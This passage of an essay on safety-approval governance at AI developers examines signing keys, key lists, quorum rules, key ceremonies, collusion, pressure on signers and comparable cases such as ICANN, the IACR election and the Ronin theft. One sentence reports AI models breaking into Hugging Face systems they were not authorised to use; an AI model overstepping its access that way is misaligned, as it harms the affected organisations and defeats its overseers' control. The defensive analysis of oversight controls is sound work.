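This could produce a lot of paperwork, and signers who face 40 trivial records a week will stop reading them. One member of the safety staff could sign the routine exemptions, and an outside auditor could examine a random tenth of them. The auditor would have a 90% chance of missing a single improper exemption, but if someone made ten, the auditor would have about a 65% chance of examining at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

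## Issuing, replacing and recovering keys

A release gate accepts a signature if the matching public key is on the company's key list. Someone who can edit the list can add their own keys, so they may not need to forge a signature or steal a key.

### Defeating the quorum rule through the key list

Suppose in November the chief executive wants to release another model and expects the safety officer to refuse. His administrator generates two new key pairs and enters one public key as the safety officer's and the other as the independent director's. The chief executive then signs the approval with his own key and both new ones. The gate finds valid signatures from all three offices and loads the model. Falsifying a record under rule A should take three signers working together, but here one signer and an administrator were enough.

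The chief executive could also remove the real safety officer's key from the list. Any stop order the safety officer signed would then fail the check, so she would lose both her veto and her power to suspend a model.

Controlling the list would help him less with rewriting old records. He could give the new keys a February start date and use them to sign an unconditional version of record 41, but this would work only if nobody outside the company had a copy of the original or its hash.

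Online elections face a similar risk. Their designers often divide the power to decrypt votes among several trustees, so that no official can read the votes alone. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, note that whoever manages the election's public notice board could replace a trustee's public key, so trustees must check that the published keys are theirs. They also warn that relying on one central authority to certify everyone's keys can undermine the purpose of dividing trust among trustees.

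In Belenios, an online voting system, trustees check that their own certificates appear in the election's list of keys. A safety officer would need to check the whole list, because the chief executive could leave the officer's key in place and add a second one for the safety office. The quorum rule should fix how many keys each office may have.

A false key is easier to recover from in a company than in an election. If nobody notices a swapped election key until after the vote, whoever holds it may already have read the ballots. A company that discovers a false key months later can still reject any approval signed with it, although customers may have been using the model in the meantime.

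### A key from creation to retirement

The safety officer's key could go through these stages:

1. Her signing device generates the key pair. The private key never leaves the device, and a witness writes down the hash of the public key.
2. Two people who know her, such as a director and the company secretary, check her identity in person. She signs a random number that they have just chosen, which proves that her device holds the private key.
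3. A new version of the key list adds her public key, her office and a start date. She and the witness compare the entry with the hash from step 1.
4. If she moves to another job, the list closes her entry for the safety function that day. If the new job also has signing authority, she gets a new key for it, so that readers never have to guess which office a signature represents.
5. If the company dismisses her, the list closes her entry at the time she leaves. It does not delete the entry, because readers still need her public key to check record 41.
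6. She hands in the device, and two witnesses watch as it erases the private key. If she keeps the device, her new signatures still won't count, provided that outside timestamps show when she made them.

### People who can sign for someone else

Someone other than the owner may be able to use a private key even if it never leaves the device that stores it. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. In 2008 an attacker broke into a signing system at Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system, and signed malicious versions of a widely used remote-login program, although Red Hat believed the key had never left its custom hardware.

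At an AI developer, the IT administrator who maintains the signing devices could reset the safety officer's PIN or install software that signs a second file whenever she approves one. The company's identity provider, the service that logs employees in, is a greater risk if the signing system accepts a login as proof of who someone is. The identity provider's administrator could reset her password, register a new phone in her name and sign as her without her involvement.

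Busy executives often let someone else clear their routine approvals. An assistant who has the chief executive's device and PIN can sign as him, and may not need any technical skill to do so. AI agents that can use staff credentials raise the same problem. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident the company discussed with Fortune, showed that models can enter systems they aren't authorized to use.

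Signing should therefore require a device that the signer carries, a PIN that nobody else knows and a physical touch for each record. The company should not be able to replace any of these through the login system. Assistants could still prepare records and arrange the meetings where people sign them.

Election organisers have found it hard to leave keys with the people who should hold them. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, trustees unlocked their devices with their fingerprints. But Benaloh and colleagues report that the election administrator controlled both the safes that held the devices and copies of the keys on thumb drives. They explain that an organiser might want copies because, if a volunteer loses a key and nobody can count the votes, people will probably blame the organiser more than the volunteer.

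### The lost key in a cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran into this problem in November 2025, after spending a month collecting electronic votes for seven positions (heise online, *WTF*). Three trustees each held part of the key material for decrypting the result, and the voting system, Helios, needed all three parts. The association said this kept any two trustees from colluding to read votes or determine the outcome (announcement reposted in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*).

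One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his private key. The association could not recover the result, so it started the election again. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association adopted a written procedure for handling keys. It also changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the votes.

Commenters on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) pointed out that the new rule still works if one key is lost but lets two trustees collude, which the old rule prevented. One commenter suggested requiring three of five keys. That would still work if two keys were lost and would stop any two trustees from decrypting votes by themselves, but it would require two more trustees.

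Copying keys is also a simple way to turn a rule that needs all three trustees into one that needs any two. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees around a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two keys, and any two trustees together have all three.

A developer should not copy this arrangement for its approvals, because losing a signing key is much less serious than losing a decryption key. The votes were unreadable without Yung's key. If the safety officer loses her device in June, anyone can still use her public key to check her March signature on record 41. She only loses the ability to sign new records until the key list contains a new key for her.

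Signers therefore don't need backups of their private keys, and a copy in the company safe would mainly help someone who wanted to sign as them. Requests for replacements are a more serious danger, because a message such as "The safety officer has lost her device, so please enrol this new one" may be honest or may be the start of the fraud described above. At the 5% yearly loss rate assumed earlier, three signers would lose a key about once in seven years, and staff turnover would add more replacements, so the administrator would see enough genuine requests for a false one to look routine.

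The keys that sign the key list are an exception, because if too many of their holders lose them, nobody can issue a valid new list, even to add replacements. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a manual for customers of the device-software company Foundries.io, warns that losing the file with these keys makes all future key updates impossible.

### Replacing keys in The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues also describe how Fedora, another version of Linux, replaced a signing key in a risky way. In August 2008 an attacker broke into the server that signed Fedora's software. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the attacker had obtained the old key, he could have sent users his own key in the same way.

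The framework that Samuel and colleagues designed for software updates makes such a takeover harder by requiring several signatures. It puts the trusted keys in a numbered "root" file, which does the job of a key list. Under the current specification of The Update Framework, a computer that trusts one version of the file accepts the next only if it meets three conditions:

- Its version number is exactly one higher.
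- Enough keyholders from the old version have signed it.
- Enough keyholders from the new version have signed it.

If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, at least two of the old keyholders and three of the new ones must sign version 2. Someone listed in both versions can count towards both totals, but each key counts only once per total. A computer that has been off for a year downloads every version it missed and checks them in order. The old keyholders' signatures show that the change came from people the computer already trusted, and the new keyholders' signatures show that enough of them have working keys.

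A developer would need to adapt the framework because a software updater mainly uses the current list of trusted keys, while an investigator looking at record 41 needs the list that was in force on 3 March. The company should therefore keep every version of the list and deposit each one with the auditor. Each approval record should also contain the hash of the list in force when the offices signed it.

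The first version of the key list needs a different kind of protection, because there are no earlier keyholders to sign it. Software makers ship their first list with their programs. An AI developer could give printed copies of its first list to the directors and the auditor at the meeting where the signers enrol.

An attacker who controls the server can also withhold a new version, so computers keep trusting old keys. Expiry dates limit how long this can last. If a developer's list expired every 90 days, the administrator could not use a list containing a dismissed employee's key for longer than that. But the people responsible would have to sign a new list every quarter even if nothing had changed. If they missed the date, the gate should refuse new approvals but leave models already in service running.

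### When the chief executive dismisses the safety officer

Suppose version 7 of a developer's key list names the safety officer, the chief executive and the director, and the same three people sign changes to the list. The chief executive dismisses the safety officer and proposes version 8, which names the officer's successor.

If all three old keyholders must sign the change, the outgoing officer can block it by refusing. Nobody can then replace her key, even after she leaves, and rule A prevents the company from approving any new model. An officer who died or disappeared would cause the same deadlock.

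If any two can sign, the chief executive and the director can install the successor without her. They count as two old keyholders and also as two new ones, so the successor doesn't need to sign either. The chief executive then needs only one friendly director to replace the person who holds the veto, and the two of them can choose who supplies the third signature that Rule A still requires on an approval.

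The company could avoid both outcomes by giving the key list its own signers. Similarly, root keys in The Update Framework only certify other keys and do not sign software. The company could appoint five signers for the list: the safety officer, the general counsel, two independent directors and an outside auditor. The chief executive would not be among the five, and any three of them could sign a new list.

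If the outgoing officer refused to sign, three of the other four list-keepers could sign without her. The chief executive might get the signature of the general counsel, who works for him, but he would still need two more signatures from among the directors and the auditor. They could refuse if they suspected that he had dismissed her to get a model released. The safety officer's seat would then be vacant and new approvals would stop, which would give him a good reason to propose a successor they trusted.

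The outgoing officer should be able to attach a signed statement to the list but not block it. If she wrote that the chief executive had dismissed her after she refused to approve a model, the directors would have to read that before signing. The company can wait a few days for her statement because she can't approve a release with her key alone, and the worst she could do with it is suspend a model for 72 hours.

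These rules would ensure that the new key belongs to the current officeholder, but not that she is independent. A chief executive entitled to appoint the officer could choose someone compliant and enrol her without breaking the rules.

Requiring the list-keepers to approve every key change would also make the safety staff wait whenever someone's device broke. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposal for The Update Framework, would let a group replace its own keys if enough of its existing keyholders signed. Under this rule, the safety officer and her deputies could replace a broken device themselves. But they could also give a key to someone outside the group, so the developer should let them enrol new devices only for people already on the list.

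### ICANN's root key ceremonies

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, has followed demanding procedures for key custody since 2010. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers operates the root key, which is used to sign the keys at the top of the domain name system, the system that translates names into network addresses. Computers that check these signatures can detect forged answers.

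IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the key. No officer may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. ICANN's two facilities, in California and Virginia, each have their own seven officers.

According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), each officer has a physical key to a safe deposit box inside the facility but does not carry any part of the root key. The box contains a credential that helps activate the signing hardware, and an officer can open it only with the ceremony administrator, who has a second key. The boxes are in one safe and the hardware is in another, and different employees know the two combinations.

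A signing ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff open both safes, and three officers take the credentials from their boxes.
2. The officers insert the credentials into the hardware one at a time to activate it.
3. Someone from the company that prepared the keys for signing reads out the hash of its request, or software checks that the request follows from the previous one.
4. The hardware signs.
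5. The participants seal the equipment and credentials in numbered, tamper-evident bags and lock them away.

An ICANN key ceremony requires at least nine people: the administrator, two internal witnesses, two people with safe combinations, three officers and a technician. Outside witnesses can attend and confirm that everyone followed the script, and ICANN streams ceremonies online. The published policy gives the PIN for every officer's smartcard, 11223344. ICANN can publish the PIN because the cards stay behind guarded doors, but a director who takes a signing device home needs a secret one.

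Seven other people hold recovery shares, and any five of them together can restore the key that encrypts the root key's backups. They keep the shares in places such as bank deposit boxes and prove every year that they still have them. The seven could not sign anything on their own, because the encrypted backups remain in ICANN's facilities.

The arrangements were tested on 11 February 2020, when staff in California found during routine maintenance that they could not open one of the safes. A ceremony was planned for the next day (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). IANA said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the delay would not interrupt service and that the ceremony could move to the replica facility in Virginia if necessary. Repair work began on Friday morning. On Saturday 15 February, Davies (2020) announced that staff had opened the safe and were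 fitting a new lock, and the ceremony was due to start within hours.

A broken lock delayed ICANN by only a few days because it had a second site and plenty of time. Its rules require each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the new signatures come into use. A developer that collects signatures only on release day has no such margin and could be tempted to skip a check if a device is lost.

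Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Four of them sent in their deposit-box keys, and ICANN's staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony would produce signatures covering nine months instead of the usual three. ICANN could sign so far ahead because it already knew which keys the root zone would use. A developer cannot sensibly approve a model nine months before testing it, so its signers need a safe way to sign from home.

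ICANN's staff can physically get to the key without the outside officers by drilling open the deposit boxes, and in some emergencies the rules allow them to. The outside officers make it hard to do this secretly. ICANN's operator keeps the list of officers, but IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* publishes their names and terms, so an officer whose name disappeared could object.

Ceremonies like these would suit a developer's key list better than its approval records. The list might change only a few times a year, and witnesses with no knowledge of AI can check that a new key belongs to the right person. Flying in outsiders for every model approval would be slow, and most of them could not judge the evidence. No community of network operators watches a developer's ceremonies, so the developer would have to invite the auditor and send the directors a recording.

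### Spare keyholders and renewed shares

ICANN's current list of keyholders includes 14 officers, seven holders of recovery shares and 12 backups. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the backups confirm their availability each year and undergo background checks every five years. Officers and holders of recovery shares who retire hand over their credentials at a final ceremony. Of the 21 non-backup seats, 17 have changed hands at least once since 2010.

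A developer could choose a spare safety officer in the same way. The board would select her before any dispute arose, and the list would show her key as inactive. If the serving safety officer fell ill or the company dismissed her, the list-keepers could activate the spare's key instead of accepting a candidate the chief executive had just found. The spare would need regular briefings, since she might have to judge a model at short notice.

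Companies that use a threshold key, perhaps to sign model files, also need to renew its shares regularly. If any two of three shares are enough to sign, a thief could steal one in January and another in June. Renewal changes the shares but not the key, so a share stolen before a renewal can't be combined with one stolen after it. Benaloh and colleagues describe doing this by adding fresh shares of zero to the existing shares.

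In the earlier example, the secret was 5, the arithmetic was modulo 17, and the safety officer, the chief executive and the director held shares of 8, 11 and 14. To renew them, the holders can add points on a line that passes through zero, such as *g(x)* = 4*x*. Its values of 4, 8 and 12 turn the shares into 12, 2 and 9. The safety officer's and director's multipliers are still 10 and 8, and 12 × 10 + 9 × 8 = 192, which is again 5 modulo 17. A thief who combines the safety officer's old share with the director's new one gets 8 × 10 + 9 × 8 = 152, which is 16 modulo 17 instead of 5. In practice, every holder contributes a random line through zero, so nobody knows the total change.

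The same method can exclude a dismissed employee. The others renew their shares without giving her a new one, and later they can create a share for her successor. But renewal can't cancel old shares that people have kept. If the dismissed officer and the director both saved their old shares, 8 and 14, those two will still reveal the secret. Benaloh and colleagues propose secure hardware that can attest to having deleted its old shares, because human trustees can do little more than promise that they deleted theirs.

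A threshold key can also be compromised when it is first created. Benaloh and colleagues show that when all three shares are required, one well-known procedure lets two dishonest participants cancel out the third's contribution, much as the chief executive could with a simple joint signature. The attack fails if participants must prove that they know the secrets behind the values they publish.

### Waiting periods for new keys

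Replacements are safer if people have time to object. When ICANN changes the root key, computers that update automatically do not trust the new key until it has been in the root zone for a set period, signed by the current key, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. In the latest replacement, this period ran from 11 January to 10 February 2025. Someone who had stolen the current key would have had to keep a false new key in public view for a month without anyone stopping them.

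ICANN then kept the new key in reserve before starting to sign with it on 11 October 2026. The long reserve period also gave ICANN a spare key in case of an emergency. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN completed the switch as planned, though it was assessing reports of problems in some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

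A developer has far fewer readers to update, so its waiting periods could be shorter. With the five list-keepers described above, the rules might look like this:

| Change to the key list | List-keepers who must sign | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a key that someone may have stolen | One, for up to 72 hours | None |
| Enrol a new device for the same person | Three | Three days |
| Enrol a new person in an office | Three | 14 days for approvals, none for stop orders |
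| Replace a list-keeper | Three from the old list and three from the new one | 30 days |
| Activate a spare key in an emergency | Two | None, but the power ends after seven days |

The exact number of approvals needed for each type of change matters less than requiring more for riskier changes. Replacing a known person's device is less risky than adding a new person, and adding a new list-keeper is riskiest because that person can affect every later change. A suspended key should not be able to sign approvals, but it should still be able to sign stop orders. Otherwise, one list-keeper could prevent the safety officer from withdrawing a model by suspending her key.

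A waiting period works only if the right people hear about the change. The root key's replacement is public, but a developer's list might be visible only on an internal page. The company should notify every current signer, the directors and the auditor at both their work and private addresses. A dismissed safety officer may be the person most likely to recognise that a replacement is improper, but she usually loses her work email the day she is dismissed.

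### Emergency powers

Waiting periods will sometimes be too long, for example if the safety officer is in hospital when a deployed model needs an urgent fix. The company should decide beforehand who may act in her place and for how long.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) gives ICANN's staff broad emergency powers. If the officers can't attend and the old signatures will soon expire, staff may drill open the deposit boxes. If neither facility is available, they may create a temporary root key elsewhere. In both cases they must film the event and attest to what they did. Once the officers or facilities are available again, staff hold an extraordinary ceremony to restore normal control.

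The procedure sets no final date for that ceremony, since nobody can know how long a disaster will last. The lack of a deadline is probably acceptable for ICANN, whose temporary key would be public and closely watched. It would be dangerous at an AI developer, where a chief executive could declare an emergency, activate a friendly deputy and never end the emergency.

An emergency entry in the key list should therefore have an end date, so that the signing power lapses without anyone withdrawing it. The gate would need to take the time from an outside service, because an administrator could set the server's clock back. Renewal should require three list-keepers instead of two, and a signed explanation of why the normal signer is still unavailable.

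The emergency signer should have only the powers the situation requires. She could approve a narrow repair or a return to an earlier model with a valid approval record, but not a new product. She should not be able to change the key list, because she could otherwise use her seven days to make herself a permanent signer.

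## Collusion, pressure and keys under common control

Even when a company issues every key to the right person, one person may be able to get all the signatures he wants. The other signers may join him willingly, sign because they fear for their jobs, or trust him and sign without reading. He may also control the computers that hold their keys. The record shows three valid signatures in all four cases, but a remedy for one may not work against another.

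### Willing conspiracy

After the accident at the chemical plant, the chief executive might persuade the safety officer and the director that the condition in record 41 will ruin the company. If all three want it gone, no quorum rule can stop them from signing a new version. Requiring a fourth signer would help only because the conspirators would have to recruit one more person, who might refuse or report them.

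Groups of three are fairly common in workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

A rule requiring three signatures would have forced the lone fraudsters, about half of the total, to find accomplices. It would probably also have stopped some of the larger groups, because many accomplices were suppliers or customers, who could not have signed for an office. A large theft may need more people, so the higher losses don't prove that collusion made the frauds worse.

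The sample has other limits. ACFE surveyed its certified examiners online from July to September 2025 and could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. It asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, so small frauds are underrepresented, and undiscovered frauds are missing. The survey also can't measure how many people gave up on a fraud because a colleague refused to help, which is the main benefit one would expect from a second signature. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the type closest to a falsified safety record, though more than half of those had several perpetrators.

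### Pressure from someone who controls jobs and pay

A chief executive can also get signatures from people who are reluctant to falsify records. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US regulator that oversees audits of listed companies, warns that even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. It says management has a "unique ability to perpetrate fraud" because managers can often manipulate the accounts directly or through others. An archived paragraph of the PCAOB standards adds that managers can instruct others to override controls that appear effective, and that a properly performed audit may miss the result. An order to sign a false record is an override of this kind, and the record would still pass a signature check because the signature is genuine.

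Auditors elsewhere will have stricter duties on fraud under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB (2025) says the changes include a sharper focus on fraud when auditors assess risks, and timely communication with management and those who oversee it. But these standards cover financial statements, so they don't require anyone to test a developer's safety approvals.

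In the ACFE survey, examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases. The figure was about one in five whether the perpetrator was a junior employee, a manager or an executive, so it does not measure pressure from the top. However, frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for ordinary employees. Employers dismissed 52% of the executives and 75% of the employees.

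A chief executive can easily pressure a safety officer he appointed. He may set her bonus, decide whether her team gets more staff and be able to dismiss her. In September he could pressure her without making a threat, by mentioning that he was reorganising the safety function and then asking her to "correct" record 41.

Requiring another signature helps if the new signer has less to fear. Suppose the safety officer would give in to pressure from the chief executive 60% of the time, and the director would give in 20% of the time. If they decide independently, the chief executive gets both signatures 12% of the time. Adding a second employee who gives in as often as the safety officer, and also decides independently, reduces this to about 7%. But if the same threat works on both employees whenever it works on one, the figure stays at 12%.

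The director in the example has no job at the company but may own shares in it. Suppose the shares are worth $5 million and would lose 10% of their value if the public learned of the condition. An honest record would then cost the director $500,000. If the company falsified the record and investigators found out, the shares might lose 40%, or $2 million. Considering only the money, the director would expect to lose less from falsification if the chance of discovery were below 25%. An outside copy could raise the chance above that level, which would give the director a financial reason to refuse.

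With an outside copy, the director would still have a motive to approve a dangerous model in March, when the launch would raise the share price and an accident was only a possibility. Paying the director a fixed fee and forbidding shareholdings would work better for that decision. Anthropic's trustees, similarly, may not directly hold company stock.

### Signing without reading, and the option-backdating scandal

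Signers may defer to one another even when nobody has colluded or been threatened. A director may assume that the safety officer checked the text, while the safety officer assumes that the lawyers did. If every signer relies on someone else, a fourth signature adds no further check, because that signer has not read the record either.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many American companies put false dates on stock option grants. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. If the shares cost $30 today but $20 three weeks ago, putting the earlier date on the grant gives the executive an immediate gain of $10 a share. Boards or their compensation committees normally approved these grants, but this did not prevent backdating.

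The approving directors may have conspired, deferred to management or not known. The oven maker TurboChef Technologies reported evidence that former managers and directors had apparently chosen some grant dates in hindsight. At other companies, the committee may have accepted whatever date management proposed.

In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie (2009) estimated how common backdating was. They studied 39,888 grants to chief executives, presidents and chairmen at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return over the previous 20 trading days from its return over the next 20. Without manipulation, about half of these differences should be negative. A company that looks back and picks a grant date when the share price was low will get a positive difference, because the price fell before that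 date and rose after it.

If a fraction *p* of grants is manipulated, the expected fraction of negative differences is *q* = 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − 2*q*. For example, if 38.5% of the differences are negative, the estimated share of manipulated grants is 23%. This estimate also includes other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but backdating seems to account for most of the effect.

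On 29 August 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring executives to report stock option grants within two business days. Before then, most had until the tenth day of the following month. The table covers grants at the market price that did not follow a regular yearly schedule, because these were the easiest and most rewarding to backdate.

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
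|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

Grants reported late made up 23% of the grants after the rule but, by these estimates, about 46% of the manipulated ones. Among grants of all types, an estimated 0.3% of those that executives reported within one day were manipulated, compared with 13.6% of the whole sample. Some companies seem to have manipulated grants even within the short time the rule allowed. An estimate based on two-day returns put manipulation at 11.8% for grants reported exactly two days after their official date.

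Prompt outside filing probably did more to reduce backdating than committee approval did. Directors approved grants both before and after August 2002, so having directors approve grants can't explain the fall. The filing rule can, because an executive who has already reported a grant's date to the SEC can't choose that date a month later.

The comparison does not isolate the rule's effect, because the rule came with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also tightened corporate governance in other ways. Backdating can also cause late filing, since a company that chooses a date three weeks in the past has already missed the deadline. Still, Heron and Lie found that the drop after the rule and the link with late filing both remained when they controlled for the year, company size and share volatility. In a smaller sample, they found no reliable link between manipulation and several governance measures,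 such as whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Manipulation was also not clearly more common when outside directors received options on the same day, which is mild evidence that a director's financial stake does not always corrupt approval. None of these measures counted how many people had approved a grant, so the study does not show what effect one more signer would have had.

Backdating would be harder to investigate in safety approvals than in stock option grants. Two professors could analyse share prices years after the grants, but no market price shows when a safety officer attached a condition to an approval. A developer therefore has even more reason to establish the date of each approval immediately. *CRS Reports on Stock Options Backdating* includes same-day filing among its policy options, and a developer could go further by blocking release until it has the auditor's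 dated receipt. A deadline alone would be weaker, since a third of option grants in the last months of 2002 missed the SEC's filing deadline, and 13% still did in 2005.

### The Ronin theft and keys under common control

A person or computer system with access to several keys can sign with all of them without their owners' agreement. Attackers exploited this in March 2022 to rob the Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between the Ethereum network and Ronin, a blockchain built by the games company Sky Mavis. Nine computers called validators each had a signing key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures.

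Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of a quorum. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the attackers got the fifth signature:

1. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic. Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the company's best-known game, gave it permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf.
2. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.
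3. Attackers later compromised a Sky Mavis employee, entered the company's systems and reached its four validators.
4. From there they used the old permission to obtain the signature of Axie DAO's validator.

On 23 March they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The company had chosen a threshold of five because some validators tended to fall behind the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, and Fortune (2022) reported that it also planned to add validators.

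Requiring eight signatures would have stopped this attack, because the thieves would have needed three more keys from outside Sky Mavis. If the company had instead added keys on its own servers and raised the threshold by the same number, the attack would still have worked, because the thieves would have obtained the added keys too.

A threshold key can have the same weakness. Multichain, another cryptocurrency bridge, spread control of its keys across several servers. After Chinese police detained its chief executive in May 2023, the team disclosed that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. In July somebody moved more than $120 million out of the bridge. In DL News's *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*, an independent security researcher said that audits should examine the legal entities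 behind the keys as well as the code.

| Arrangement | Signers or shares | Organisations or accounts an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin as designed | Five of nine validators | Two: Sky Mavis and any outside validator |
| Ronin in March 2022 | Five of nine validators | One: Sky Mavis |
| Multichain | Several servers | One: the chief executive's cloud account |
| Record 41, if one administrator can control all three signing tablets | Three of three offices | One: the administrator's account |

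A developer can do the same count for its own signers. It should list everyone and everything that can use each key, including assistants, device administrators, cloud accounts and temporary permissions, and then find the smallest group that can reach the quorum. It should repeat the count after every reorganisation or emergency, because a permission like Axie DAO's may stay in place after the reason for it has ended.

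Officers who approve a model can stop and read before signing, unlike Ronin's validators, which were computers that signed automatically. Officers lose this advantage if an administrator can make their tablets sign without them. Ronin's withdrawals appeared on a public blockchain, a kind of record most developers lack, but they went unnoticed for six days because nobody at Sky Mavis was monitoring large withdrawals. An auditor who stores the hashes of approval records should therefore compare them regularly with the company's current files.

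### When all three signers replace record 41

Suppose in September the chief executive, the safety officer and the director all agree to remove the condition. They write a new version of record 41 with the same model hash and test reports, date it 3 March, and sign it with the keys they held in March. The new version passes every check the original passed.

Linking the records by their hashes doesn't stop them either. Replacing one record then means replacing every later one, which would be a serious obstacle for a chief executive acting alone, but the three people who signed those records can sign the replacements in an afternoon.

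Someone outside the group can still expose the replacement if they kept a copy of the original, as the safety officer's deputy might have done in March. The copy's three signatures are valid, so the conspirators can't plausibly accuse the deputy of forging it. They could claim that the conditional version was a rejected draft, or that they signed it later by mistake, and nobody could prove which version came first without an independent date. But they would have to explain why all three had signed two contradictory records with the same number.

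If the auditor received the original on 4 March, the order is no longer in doubt. Adding another holder of outside copies is therefore often more useful than adding another signer. A fourth signer has to understand the evidence and resist pressure in September, and may delay a release, while a copy holder only has to receive the file in March and produce it when asked. The company should use at least two holders with no common owner or client relationship, because an auditor who fears losing a large customer might fail to produce the file.

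Outside copies don't help if the three signers left the condition out of the record in March, because the auditor's copy will be false too. Only people who knew what the safety team had recommended can correct the record, so the company has to make it safe for them to speak.

### Making the signers more independent

A director who receives a "corrected" record 41 in September needs advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for the chief executive. The lawyer might point out that signing a March date in September could amount to fraud. The director should also have a signing device that the company's IT staff can't manage. These measures cost little compared with training a model. They protect against common control and some kinds of pressure, but not against a director who is willing to collude.

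The independent directors could appoint the safety officer for a fixed term of, say, four years, set her pay and require a majority vote with written reasons to dismiss her. Her bonus should not depend on release dates. If the company dismisses her after she refuses to sign, she should keep her shares or receive cash for them, because otherwise the refusal could cost her several years' pay. These protections make it harder to remove an incompetent officer, and a chief executive can still exclude her from meetings or leave her team understaffed. They are still the most important protection against pressure, because an officer who can't afford to lose her job may not use her veto.

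**Rotation.** A successor who reads old files may notice what a predecessor concealed. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $50,000 when the perpetrator had worked at the organisation for less than a year and $200,000 after more than ten years, although long-serving staff also tend to have more senior jobs. Only 27% of the victim organisations had job rotation or mandatory holidays. Replacing a safety officer every year would waste expertise that is hard to find. As a compromise, her deputy could take over for two full weeks each year, with access to all earlier records. Her term should not be renewable, because an officer hoping for a second term has a reason to please whoever decides whether she gets it.

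*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI developers examine how companies make safety decisions, read governance records and interview staff. Its safeguards for auditors' independence include cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and the industry, and disclosure of financial relationships. A safety officer interviewed without her manager present could tell the auditor that somebody had pressed her to sign. But a determined group might still deceive the auditor. Of the paper's four levels of assurance, only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible.

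**Protected reporting.** Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, compared with 15% for internal audit and about 2% for external audit. More than half of the tips came from employees. Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. These figures don't prove that the channel caused the difference, since organisations that set one up may be better run in general.

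When people reported outside a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor. That would be a poor route for a safety researcher who remembers the condition in record 41, because the supervisor may be one of the signers. Reports should go to an outside lawyer who works for the independent directors, with a copy to the auditor, and confidentiality agreements should expressly allow this. A developer that can make only one improvement beyond outside copies should probably choose a reporting channel, because reports can expose all four problems, including a conspiracy among the signers.

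### Whether more signers dilute responsibility

Critics of long signature lists can reply that each added person feels less responsible. Suppose a safety officer who signs alone has an 80% chance of noticing a missing condition, and so a 20% chance of missing it. Three equally careful, independent signers would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each expects the others to check and has just a 30% chance of noticing, all three would miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), which is worse than one officer signing alone. Three signers do better than one only if each has more than about a 42% chance of noticing.

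These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how carefully executives read safety approvals. The objection is strongest when all the signers do the same job and weaker when each has to vouch for something different, as the safety officer, chief executive and director do in the fuller version of record 41. None of them can then assume that another has done the check. A company should also name one person who is responsible for the whole release.

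The company could test how much its signers read of what they sign. Once or twice a year, the auditor could remove a condition from a draft, give the draft a serial number that the release gate will reject, and send it for signature. If no signer notices the missing condition, the company should cut the number of records they have to sign before it adds another signer.

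## Disowning a signature by claiming that the key was stolen

If an auditor holds a copy of record 41, the chief executive may decide that rewriting the record is too risky and deny that he signed it instead. In September he tells the inquiry that someone stole his private key in February and used it in March to approve a condition he had never seen.

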